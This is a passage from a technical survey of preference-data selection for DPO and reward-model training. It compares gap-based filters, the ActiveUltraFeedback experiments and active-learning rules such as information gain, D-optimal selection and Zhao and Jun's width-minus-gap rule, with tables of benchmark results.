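*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* tests the opposite policy, keeping only the 10% of pairs with the smallest predicted gaps. The researchers predicted the gaps with an existing Llama 3 model trained with DPO, then used the selected pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the language model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, both in percent.

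| Data set | Win rate: smallest gaps | Random tenth | All pairs | Accuracy: smallest gaps | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

Training on the tenth of comparisons with the smallest gaps beat training on a random tenth every time. For the language model, all four differences favored the smallest gaps, but none was larger than the benchmark's standard error. For the reward model, the differences were as large as 4 points.

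The researchers justify their rule by the size of DPO's gradient, which is proportional to σ(−gap). This factor is 0.5 at a predicted gap of zero and only 0.05 at a gap of 3 logits, so close pairs change the model more. But the factor keeps growing as the gap becomes negative, reaching 0.95 at −3, so a large gradient can come from a wrong label as easily as from an informative comparison.

The rule ranks pairs by the signed gap, not by its size. If the scoring model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, as seems likely, it disagrees with the label of every selected pair. The experiment would then test the value of labels that the model disagrees with, and the data might not include any pairs with gaps near zero.

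The loss that Gao and colleagues use to rank pairs falls steadily as the signed gap rises, so the two methods rank pairs by the same kind of quantity but keep opposite ends of the ranking. The experiment includes a comparison with Gao and colleagues' method, but the researchers describe that method as selecting for wide margins and low reward-model uncertainty, and they limit it to a tenth of the data. The original method ranked pairs by held-out loss and kept half of UltraFeedback, so the comparison is not a fair test of it.

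How useful a pair is may also depend on which model trains on it. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on 3,000 validation pairs. If the two gradients point in a similar direction, a small training step on the pair should improve the model's predictions on the validation set.

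Researchers calculated the influence of each of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two small models. They then divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. On separate test pairs, training on the lowest third made predictions worse. Training on the highest third reduced the loss at first, but the loss later rose even though the average score gap kept widening, because some gaps were becoming very wide while many others narrowed. Only the middle third brought steady improvement.

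Influence rose with the model's own predicted gap (correlation 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B), so a filter that keeps the widest predicted gaps would also keep many of the pairs that led to overfitting. Because the gradients come from the model being trained, a pair can help one model and harm another. Zhang and colleagues therefore select pairs separately for each model, using the predicted gap and a second measure, both of which take little compute. They report that training on 50 to 64% of the pairs raised win rate by an average of 13.58% over training on all the data.

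### A wide gap without variety

Geng and colleagues proposed the delta learning hypothesis in 2025. It holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. Their method pairs a large model's response with one from a small model in the same family, without using a judge. The Olmo 3 developers also built pairs this way.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared this recipe with eight other methods of choosing pairs. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected responses from 30 models in 12 families. Twenty small neural networks predicted each response's score, and the spread of their predictions showed how uncertain the score was. For most of the methods, a larger language model then scored only the two selected responses, each from 1 to 5. The researchers retrained the small networks after every 64 prompts.

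One new rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair of responses with the widest plausible gap in score. It gives each response an upper and a lower bound, equal to the predicted score plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty, and finds the largest difference between one response's upper bound and another's lower bound. Another new rule, DRTS, draws a random score for each response from between its bounds and picks the response with the highest score, then redraws all the scores and picks the response with the lowest.

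The experiments used each data set to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the average rated gap in each data set and the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Downstream" is the average of four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

| Selection rule | Rated gap | Downstream gain | RewardBench 2 gain |
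|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four against a random other (UltraFeedback's rule) | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen against small Qwen | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely best responses (DTS) | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Two likely best responses (MaxMinLCB) | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
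| DRTS | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

For DPO, the four rules with the widest gaps clearly did best. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than training on 60,000 random pairs.

The results were different for reward models, where the Qwen pairs did by far the worst despite having wider gaps than random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety. Every pair contrasts the same two writers, so the features that distinguish them tend to vary together, and the data can't show which of those features people value. A reward model could do well on such pairs just by recognizing which Qwen model wrote each response. Since no judge compared the responses, some of the labels are probably wrong too. DPO is less sensitive to both problems because a model can improve by writing more like the large Qwen and less like the small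 one.

At the other extreme, InfoMax's pairs had an average gap of only 0.51, yet a reward model trained on them was slightly better than one trained on random pairs. So a data set can be poor for DPO and still contain useful information about preferences.

DeltaUCB's lead on RewardBench 2 is less secure than it looks in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated its selection with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.282, down from 0.339 and almost the same as for random pairs. Part of the drop may be because they tuned the selection settings separately for DPO and for reward models. On three other collections of prompts, DeltaUCB beat random pairs by 0.02 to 0.04, and they count differences of at least 0.02 as significant. The downstream gain held up better, averaging 0.101 over the five seeds.

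Variety among the candidates also matters for DPO. In a separate test, DRTS gained 0.112 with responses from all 30 models but only 0.017 with the 15 largest, presumably because nearly all their responses were good and so offered few wide gaps. Using the five largest and five smallest models, with a third of the responses, it gained 0.090. The nine rules did not include D-optimal selection, which would have directly accounted for differences in features.

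### Why the results conflict

The findings probably disagree partly because the studies measured gaps differently. When Pang and colleagues replaced the rated gap in MixDPO with a reward model's predicted gap, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 7.1%. They also used a tenth of the learning rate in that run, so the measure may account for only part of the drop. Selecting by signed gap adds to the confusion because it puts close pairs and pairs whose labels the gap measure contradicts on a single scale of difficulty. Deng and colleagues found that models trained on pairs with the most negative reward-model margins did much worse than models trained on pairs with margins near zero.

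Most of the labels also come from models. On a set of human judgments from AlpacaEval, Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. When such a judge scores two responses 4.9 and 4.7, the label may be a poor guide to which one people would prefer, so training on it may not help, even if a careful human's label would have been informative. The experiments with small predicted gaps did include human labels. On SHP, which consists of human preferences, training on the tenth of the data with the smallest gaps worked about as well as training on all of it. On Anthropic's human comparisons, reward-model accuracy was 70.5% with the smallest-gap tenth, 68.0% with a random tenth, and 71.1% with all the data.

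DPO itself accounts for another part. Melikidze and colleagues repeated their experiment with IPO and SimPO, which train on the same pairs with different loss functions:

| Selection rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Two likely best responses (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| Large Qwen against small Qwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
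| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

DeltaUCB's large advantage over random pairs under DPO almost vanished under the other two methods, and the Qwen pairs fell behind random ones. DTS, which pairs two strong responses, gained over five times as much with IPO as with DPO. Close pairs did not always help this much, and MaxMinLCB gained only 0.007 with either IPO or DPO. The wide-gap rules also still reached their best results with fewer pairs. But much of the apparent harm from close pairs seems to depend on the training method, although DPO also made three passes over the data while the other methods made one.

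A wide gap often comes with a better chosen response, so an effect of quality may look like an effect of the gap. When Xiao and colleagues kept the rejected response fixed and improved the chosen one, the gap and the quality rose together. Their comparison between win rates of 48.2% and 34.6% avoids this problem, because the chosen response stayed at the same point and only the rejected one changed. In the ActiveUltraFeedback data, DTS had better chosen responses than DeltaUCB, with average scores of 4.86 and 4.71, but gained far less under DPO. Pang and colleagues also trained on 2,000 pairs with tied ratings, once with two good responses in each pair and once with two bad ones. The good pairs gave win rates of 2.7% for Llama 3 8B and 4.2% for Mistral 7B, and the bad pairs gave 2.9% and 3.3%. Quality by itself therefore explains little of the advantage of wide gaps.

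The benchmarks are another source of uncertainty. Pang and colleagues reran Gao and colleagues' method on Llama 3 8B with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The method's length-controlled win rate, originally 6.7 points above DPO's, was now half a point below it, although its uncorrected win rate was still far higher. Gao and colleagues list the method's tendency towards longer answers as a limitation, so part of its apparent benefit may come from length.

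These benchmarks also respond little to the amount of data. Training on a random tenth of UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 17.5%, and training on the full set gave 18.4%. The benchmarks therefore can't show well whether experimental design achieves the same precision with fewer judgments. Reward models in ActiveUltraFeedback needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match those trained on the original data set.

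Few of the scores test fine distinctions directly. Melikidze and colleagues use the ties section of RewardBench 2 to measure sensitivity to similar answers. When they trained the same reward model with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.072 on this section, compared with 0.011 for the overall score. A filter would therefore have to change the ties score by well over 0.1 before a comparison of one run with the filter and one without could detect the effect.

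## Rules for choosing the next comparison

The ActiveUltraFeedback experiment collected its judgments in rounds and used the answers so far to choose the next pairs, an approach called active learning. In each round, a rule scores every candidate pair based on the current model, judges compare the highest-scoring pairs, and the developer retrains the model. The rules differ most in how they treat close pairs, and some can't distinguish a balanced pair from a near-duplicate.

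### Looking for 50/50 predictions

Entropy sampling scores a pair by how unpredictable the judge's answer is. If the model predicts that the first item wins with probability p, the score in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This entropy is 1 bit at p = 50% and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes more certain. In the sky example, answer A has a predicted win rate of 55% against its padded copy B, so that comparison scores 0.99 bits. Comparing A with D scores only 0.28 bits.

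A model may predict 50% because there is too little data to predict which item is better, or because the items are equally good according to the data. A new judgment adds much information only in the first case, but the entropy score is the same in both. For example, a text paired with an exact copy of itself always gets the maximum score of 1 bit.

A rule from robotics called volume removal has the same flaw. People watch two movements of a robot and choose the one they prefer. The program keeps many candidate sets of weights, each with a probability. After an answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that the candidate gave to that answer. If p̄ is the candidates' average prediction, a win for the first option removes 1 − p̄ of the total probability, and a win for the second removes p̄. The rule picks the question that removes the most in the worse of these two cases:

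score = min( p̄, 1 − p̄ )

The volume-removal score can't exceed one half, and two identical options reach that maximum because every candidate predicts 50% under the Bradley-Terry model. The answer then halves every candidate's probability, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one restores their original values. With two options, volume removal ranks pairs in the same order as the entropy of p̄.

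### Known ties and unknown preferences

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used a score that separates the two meanings of a 50% prediction. The expected information gain is the amount by which an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the model's parameters. Calculating it directly would mean updating the model for every possible answer to every question. They expressed it through the predictions instead:

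information gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

The averages are over the candidate sets of weights. The first term measures how uncertain the program's prediction of the answer is, and the second measures how unsure the judge would be.

If every candidate predicts 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. Now suppose the first item wins either 10% or 90% of the time, and the program assigns these two rates equal probability. The average prediction is still 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. But each candidate gives one outcome a 90% probability, so the second term is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits. After a single judgment, the program assigns 90% probability to one of the two win rates.

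In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used this score instead of volume removal to choose a robot's questions. They give an example of two questions whose answers are equally hard for the robot to predict, where the person finds one easy and has no idea how to answer the other. Information gain is higher for the easy question. In simulations and a user study, the method produced easier questions and learned people's preferences faster.

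In a follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain. The tasks included a driving simulation and a physical robot. Information gain led to significantly faster learning in every task and also to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

A preference for easy questions may seem to contradict the advice to compare items that are close in value. Both follow from the same formula at different stages of learning. In the example with 10% and 90%, the gap is 2.2 logits in one direction or the other, so the judge finds the question easy even though the program can't predict the answer. Later, when the program knows the gap to within a small standard error s, the gain is approximately

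0.72 × p(1 − p) × s² bits

For a given s, this is largest at a tie. But s grows with the feature differences, so near-duplicates score poorly at every stage.

The score depends on the program's estimate of its own uncertainty, which is hard to get right for large neural networks. It also assumes that all judges share one set of weights. Suppose that half the population prefers the first item 90% of the time, and the other half prefers the second just as strongly. Under the assumption of shared weights, the predicted gain may be 0.53 bits, but an anonymous judge's answer is actually random, with even odds for each item.

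Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that the score can also favour irrelevant data because it ignores which inputs the model will receive. For example, comparing two answers written in rhyme might provide a lot of information about a reward model's parameters, even if users hardly ever ask for rhyme. They propose measuring the expected gain in information about predictions instead.

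Choosing the highest-scoring pairs as a batch can be wasteful, because they may all provide nearly the same information. BatchBALD, a popular extension of the method, scores the whole batch jointly to avoid this. However, *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) found that BatchBALD can confuse noise in the answers with uncertainty that more data would reduce, which information gain is supposed to distinguish.

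### Weighing features against outcomes

Maximum difference scores a pair by the size of its predicted gap, the opposite of entropy sampling. It favours the same kind of pair as a margin filter, so it avoids both near-duplicates and balanced pairs. Judges will nearly always give the predicted answer, so the rule is poor at measuring weights. It may still suit a developer who mainly wants examples of very good and very bad responses.

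A third approach uses only the feature differences x, not the predictions. It picks the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the sum of x xᵀ. This avoids near-duplicate pairs but doesn't favor pairs with uncertain outcomes over pairs with obvious ones.

D-optimal selection multiplies each x xᵀ by p(1 − p) before adding them up, so it maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information itself. If the determinant includes earlier judgments, one new judgment multiplies it by

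1 + p(1 − p) × s²

where s is again the standard error of the pair's estimated gap. This has the same two ingredients as the approximation for information gain, so the two rules usually rank pairs alike once the model is fairly accurate.

The table applies the rules to the four pairs used earlier to separate scale from direction. An answer's value is its clarity plus twice its accuracy. The model has estimated both weights correctly, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.5 for each.

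| Accuracy | Clarity | Predicted gap (logits) | Entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Growth of determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.06 | −0.12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0008 | 0.1% |
| +0.6 | −1.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.070 | 11% |
| +1.32 | −0.24 | 2.4 | 0.41 | 0.027 | 3% |
| +1.2 | +0.6 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.017 | 2% |

Entropy sampling can't distinguish the near-duplicate in the first row from the balanced pair in the second, although the balanced pair gives almost 90 times as much information. Maximum difference picks the pair in the last row. If the earlier data cover both features evenly, the rule that ignores predictions rates the last three pairs equally, because the feature differences within those pairs are equally large overall. Information gain and D-optimal selection pick the balanced pair.

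Shen and colleagues adapted D-optimal selection to reward models by using the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as the features. The final score is a weighted sum of these outputs, so the formulas for feature weights apply to that layer. They retrained the whole network after each round, so the features also changed.

They compared eight rules, including all those above except volume removal. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data sets, the responses came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and existing reward models supplied the judgments. In each round, pairing the ten responses to each of 500 prompts gave 22,500 possible pairs, and they applied the rules to a random 20,000 of these. They then tested how well the trained reward model ranked 500 new responses to the same prompt, and how good its top choice was. Over five runs,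 the two versions of D-optimal selection, with and without earlier judgments in the determinant, gave the best and most stable results.

Both versions worked better with small batches than with large ones, perhaps partly because of a shortcut in the calculation. Finding the best set of several hundred pairs is intractable, so Shen and colleagues approximate the determinant with a formula that scores each pair separately. Two copies of a useful pair then get the same score, and both can enter the batch. With small batches, the developer retrains the model before choosing many pairs of the same kind.

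Shen and colleagues also allowed pairs of responses to different prompts. Every rule became more efficient, and entropy sampling improved the most. One possible reason is that responses with similar predicted values are often near-duplicates when they share a prompt, but seldom when they don't. Simulated judges can score any two texts, but a person might struggle to say whether a response about the sky is better than one about tax law.

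Shen and colleagues note that the method depends on informative features. If the last layer barely represents padding, D-optimal selection won't prioritise pairs that differ in padding. The experiment's judgments also all follow a single reward model, which makes them more consistent than people's, so the experiment tests the rules under favourable conditions.

### Getting every pair in the right order

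D-optimal selection tries to measure all the weights well. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that this wastes judgments if the goal is to predict the winner of every pair. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the highest value of

confidence width − |predicted gap|

The width is the distance from the estimated gap to either end of its confidence interval. The score is positive only if the interval includes zero, so that the order of the two items is still in doubt. (DeltaUCB also combines these quantities, but it adds the uncertainty to the gap because it is looking for pairs that may be far apart.)

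Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 logits with a width of 2, and another has a gap of 0.1 with a width of 0.6. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear and the score is −1. The second runs from −0.5 to 0.7 and scores 0.5, so Zhao and Jun's rule selects the second pair. If the widths are two standard errors, D-optimal selection chooses the first pair, because its value of p(1 − p)s² is twice as high.

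The rule doesn't favor near-duplicates. Shrinking all of a pair's feature differences by the same factor also shrinks its width and gap by that factor, so the order of a near-duplicate is exactly as uncertain as that of a pair with larger differences in the same proportions. As long as the order is in doubt, the pair with larger differences scores higher, and judgments on it settle the order of the near-duplicate too. In the table of four pairs, with a width of two standard errors, the near-duplicate scores 0.13, the balanced pair scores 1.34, and the other two have negative scores.

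Zhao and Jun illustrate the possible saving with d pairs, each of which depends on a separate weight. All the gaps are 1 logit except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule that always asks about the widest confidence interval, as in G-optimal design, spreads the judgments almost evenly. It has to keep going until the hardest pair is settled, so the total grows in proportion to d/ε². The greedy rule stops asking about each pair once its order is clear, and its total grows as d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are

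d/ε² = 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000

d + 1/ε² = 100 + 100 = 200

The ratio of 50 to 1 is a fair guide to the saving, but the absolute numbers leave out constants and logarithms. A lower bound from Zhao and Jun implies that any method needs at least about 3,600 judgments on average to order all 100 pairs in this example correctly with 95% probability. The example suits the rule unusually well, because only one pair is hard and the easy ones share no features with it.

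The rule saves comparisons but can leave the size of a gap uncertain. It may stop selecting a pair as soon as the pair's confidence interval excludes zero, when an estimated gap of 1 logit could still be anywhere from just above 0 to almost 2. That is enough to order the two items but not to know how far apart they are, which matters when reinforcement learning uses the scores. If two items are exactly tied, a case the theory excludes, their interval will usually continue to include zero. Once the other pairs are settled, the rule can then use the rest of the budget comparing two items that have no correct order.

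Zhao and Jun also propose a more elaborate algorithm with a formal guarantee. It looks for the design that minimizes the largest value of

variance of the estimated gap ÷ gap²

so that small gaps get the most precise estimates. At the end, it has judges compare all the selected pairs again and fits the final model only to the fresh answers, which avoids the bias from choosing pairs adaptively. The greedy rule has no such step, so its confidence intervals are less trustworthy.

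One test of the greedy rule used Anthropic's human comparisons. The language model that produced the features stayed fixed, and only the final weights were trained on the answers, which arrived in batches of 50. Over 50 random splits of the data, training on the comparisons the rule chose predicted held-out judgments more accurately than using any of the five alternatives, including random choice. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little, while choosing the comparisons with predictions nearest 50% started slowly and almost caught up. The researchers think D-optimal selection stalled because their version didn't use the labels.

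The trained reward models also chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models judged the choices. On average, the greedy rule did better than every alternative at three budgets and with both judges, but some confidence intervals for the differences included zero. Its advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones.

In an experiment on artificial data, a rule that chose pairs with predicted probabilities nearest 50% spent most of its judgments on near-duplicates. Of the 100 pairs, 60 had large feature differences and gaps between 0.61 and 1 logit. The other 40 were the near-duplicates, with feature differences only 15% as large and gaps below 0.1 logit. Their differences all lay along the same direction, apart from the small part that determined the gaps, so judging them gave little information about the other features. At both 10,048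 and 20,000 judgments, the rule had settled the order of far fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice. A practical version of Zhao and Jun's more elaborate algorithm settled the most, but the test counted a pair as settled by almost the same criterion that the algorithm uses to choose questions.

### Active selection against random selection

The share of informative pairs in the pool limits how much active selection can improve on random choice. If half the pairs are equally informative and the rest are uninformative, a perfect rule needs half as many judgments as random choice. If only one pair in a hundred is informative, it needs a hundredth as many. Real rules gain less because they rely on estimates of which pairs are informative.

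*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared information gain with random choice on 12 control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk. After eight warm-up answers, each program selected 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Simulated judges answered them, and roughly 5 to 15% of their answers were wrong. Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty, including their own method, PreferenceEKF, which tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's parameters. The table shows how much active selection improved predictions, averaged over the course of learning.

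| Method for estimating uncertainty | Advantage over random choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained most from active selection, but PreferenceEKF beat it by 0.05 when both chose their questions actively. Active selection added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF, so even with random questions PreferenceEKF did better than the ensemble with actively chosen ones. In these tests, using the better model therefore helped more than choosing questions actively.

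The choice of rule also mattered. The two best methods did no better with entropy sampling or disagreement than with random questions. Disagreement is a common rule that picks the pair on which the sampled models differ most about the winner. It can select a pair even when the models all show it to be nearly tied. If half the models give one option a 51% chance of winning and the other half give it 49%, they disagree as much as possible about the winner, yet the information gain is only 0.0003 bits.

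When Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with crowdsourced human judgments, none of the five methods did better with actively selected questions than with random ones, and all of them predicted the judgments poorly. The researchers suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a model of a single annotator can't represent. Active selection may then keep choosing pairs on which people disagree, because the model treats the disagreement as uncertainty that more answers would resolve.

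This is consistent with Zhao and Jun's success with human labels, because the tests differed in almost every respect. Zhao and Jun learned only the final weights on top of a language model's features, and collected labels in batches of 50. Zhou and Biyik trained small neural networks on robot movements with 60 questions in total. The ActiveUltraFeedback results fall between these two results, since InfoMax's uncertain pairs slightly helped the reward model but didn't help DPO.

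Better predictions of preferences may not lead to better behaviour either. When Zhou and Biyik trained control programs using the reward models each method had produced, the programs performed about equally well.

A developer can check with little extra work whether active selection helps enough to justify the effort, by choosing some of the pairs at random and comparing the model trained on them with the model trained on the actively selected pairs. A separate random test set can also show whether adaptive selection has inflated the spread of the estimated scores. The table lists the rules by the goal each one suits.

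| Rule | Goal | Near-duplicate pairs | Balanced pairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy sampling | Find unpredictable answers | Selects them | Selects them | Treats known ties as unknown preferences |
| Volume removal | Rule out candidate weights | Selects them, even identical items | Selects them | Same as entropy sampling |
| Information gain | Learn all the weights | Avoids them | Selects them while the trade-off is uncertain | Needs a good estimate of the model's uncertainty |
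| Maximum difference | Find very good and very bad responses | Avoids them | Avoids them | Most answers are predictable |
| Feature differences only | Cover all the features | Avoids them | Selects them along with lopsided pairs | Spends judgments on obvious answers |
| D-optimal, last layer | Learn all the weights | Avoids them | Selects them while the trade-off is uncertain | Depends on the quality of the features |
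| Width minus gap | Order every pair correctly | Gives them low priority | Selects them until their order is clear | Can get stuck on exact ties and measures wide gaps roughly |
| Random choice | Provide a baseline and check the scale | Selects them as often as they occur | Selects them as often as they occur | Wasteful when few pairs are informative |
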